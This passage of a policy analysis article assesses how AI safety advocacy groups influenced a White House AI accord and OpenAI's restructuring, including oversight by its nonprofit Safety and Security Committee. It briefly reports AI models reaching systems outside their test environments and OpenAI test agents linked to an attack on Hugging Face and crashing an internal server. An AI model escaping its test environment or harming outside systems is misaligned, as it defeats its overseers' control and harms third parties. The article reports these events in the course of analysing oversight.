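The arrangement follows from a view the White House had expressed before the signing. In mid-September an official told Curi that the leading companies had not agreed on anything and needed a consensus about what they wanted. If they thought the situation was so dire, the official said, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". At the signing, Vice President JD Vance likewise praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

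The official is right that any lab can slow down alone, but "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement that Page Hedley's Guidelight helped to organise, asked for help with the harder problem of slowing down together. Competing companies that agree to limit what they produce may run into antitrust law, so they might need the government's help to reach the consensus the government wants. None of the Accord's four layers provides a tool for pacing development. The statement is Guidelight's best-known work so far, and the government has at most replied to its main request by sending the problem back to the companies.

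Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI and co-wrote AVERI's proposal, told Curi that the companies' voluntary steps were good but depended only on their goodwill.

AVERI probably didn't bring about the Accord's promise of outside audits either. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators, and Altman had welcomed the idea, more than two weeks before the signing. The signing also followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, and those incidents probably did more than any policy paper to bring the subject to the president's attention. AVERI had helped make independent auditing a familiar idea by then, but the vague third layer contains none of its specific recommendations on assurance levels or independence.

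### "Not For Private Gain"

State officials have gone further than the White House in one case, because OpenAI began as a charity. At the end of 2024 the company planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Its nonprofit parent would no longer control the business. In April 2025 a group that included Hedley and other former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control.

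Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. By then, Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing the plan for months, other charities were campaigning against it, and Elon Musk was suing to stop it. The former employees did not start the process that led to the decision, but their letter may have hastened it, and they could explain with some authority why they had believed in the nonprofit structure.

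The attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in October 2025, in return for 20 concessions. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors. When those directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or stop a model's release. But the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, and Not For Private Gain still regards it as a major loss for the public.

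The former staff therefore got part of what they had asked for. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the highest grade of uptake. OpenAI has promised two public officials that it will obey if the committee decides a warning from METR or Transluce is serious enough, but the committee is free to ignore the warning.

The committee has apparently used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had held up others. He said the company had not resisted. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee.

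The campaign's September 2026 update is more critical of how the nonprofit has supervised the company. In late June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release was of little use, since the danger came from a model still in testing.

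The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board and not on the corporation's. The agreement required a second such director within a year. Paul Christiano, who recently joined the nonprofit's board, may meet that requirement if he stays off the corporation's board.

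OpenAI also owes the public a yearly report on its progress towards its mission. The campaign wants the first one to state what counts as a safety and security decision, what resources the committee has, how the company informed it of this year's incidents, and whether the committee would keep its powers if OpenAI sold shares to the public. These are reasonable questions, and OpenAI could answer several by publishing existing documents. The attorneys general are better placed than any outside institution to insist on answers, but only because OpenAI was founded as a charity. They have no comparable power over Google, Meta or xAI.
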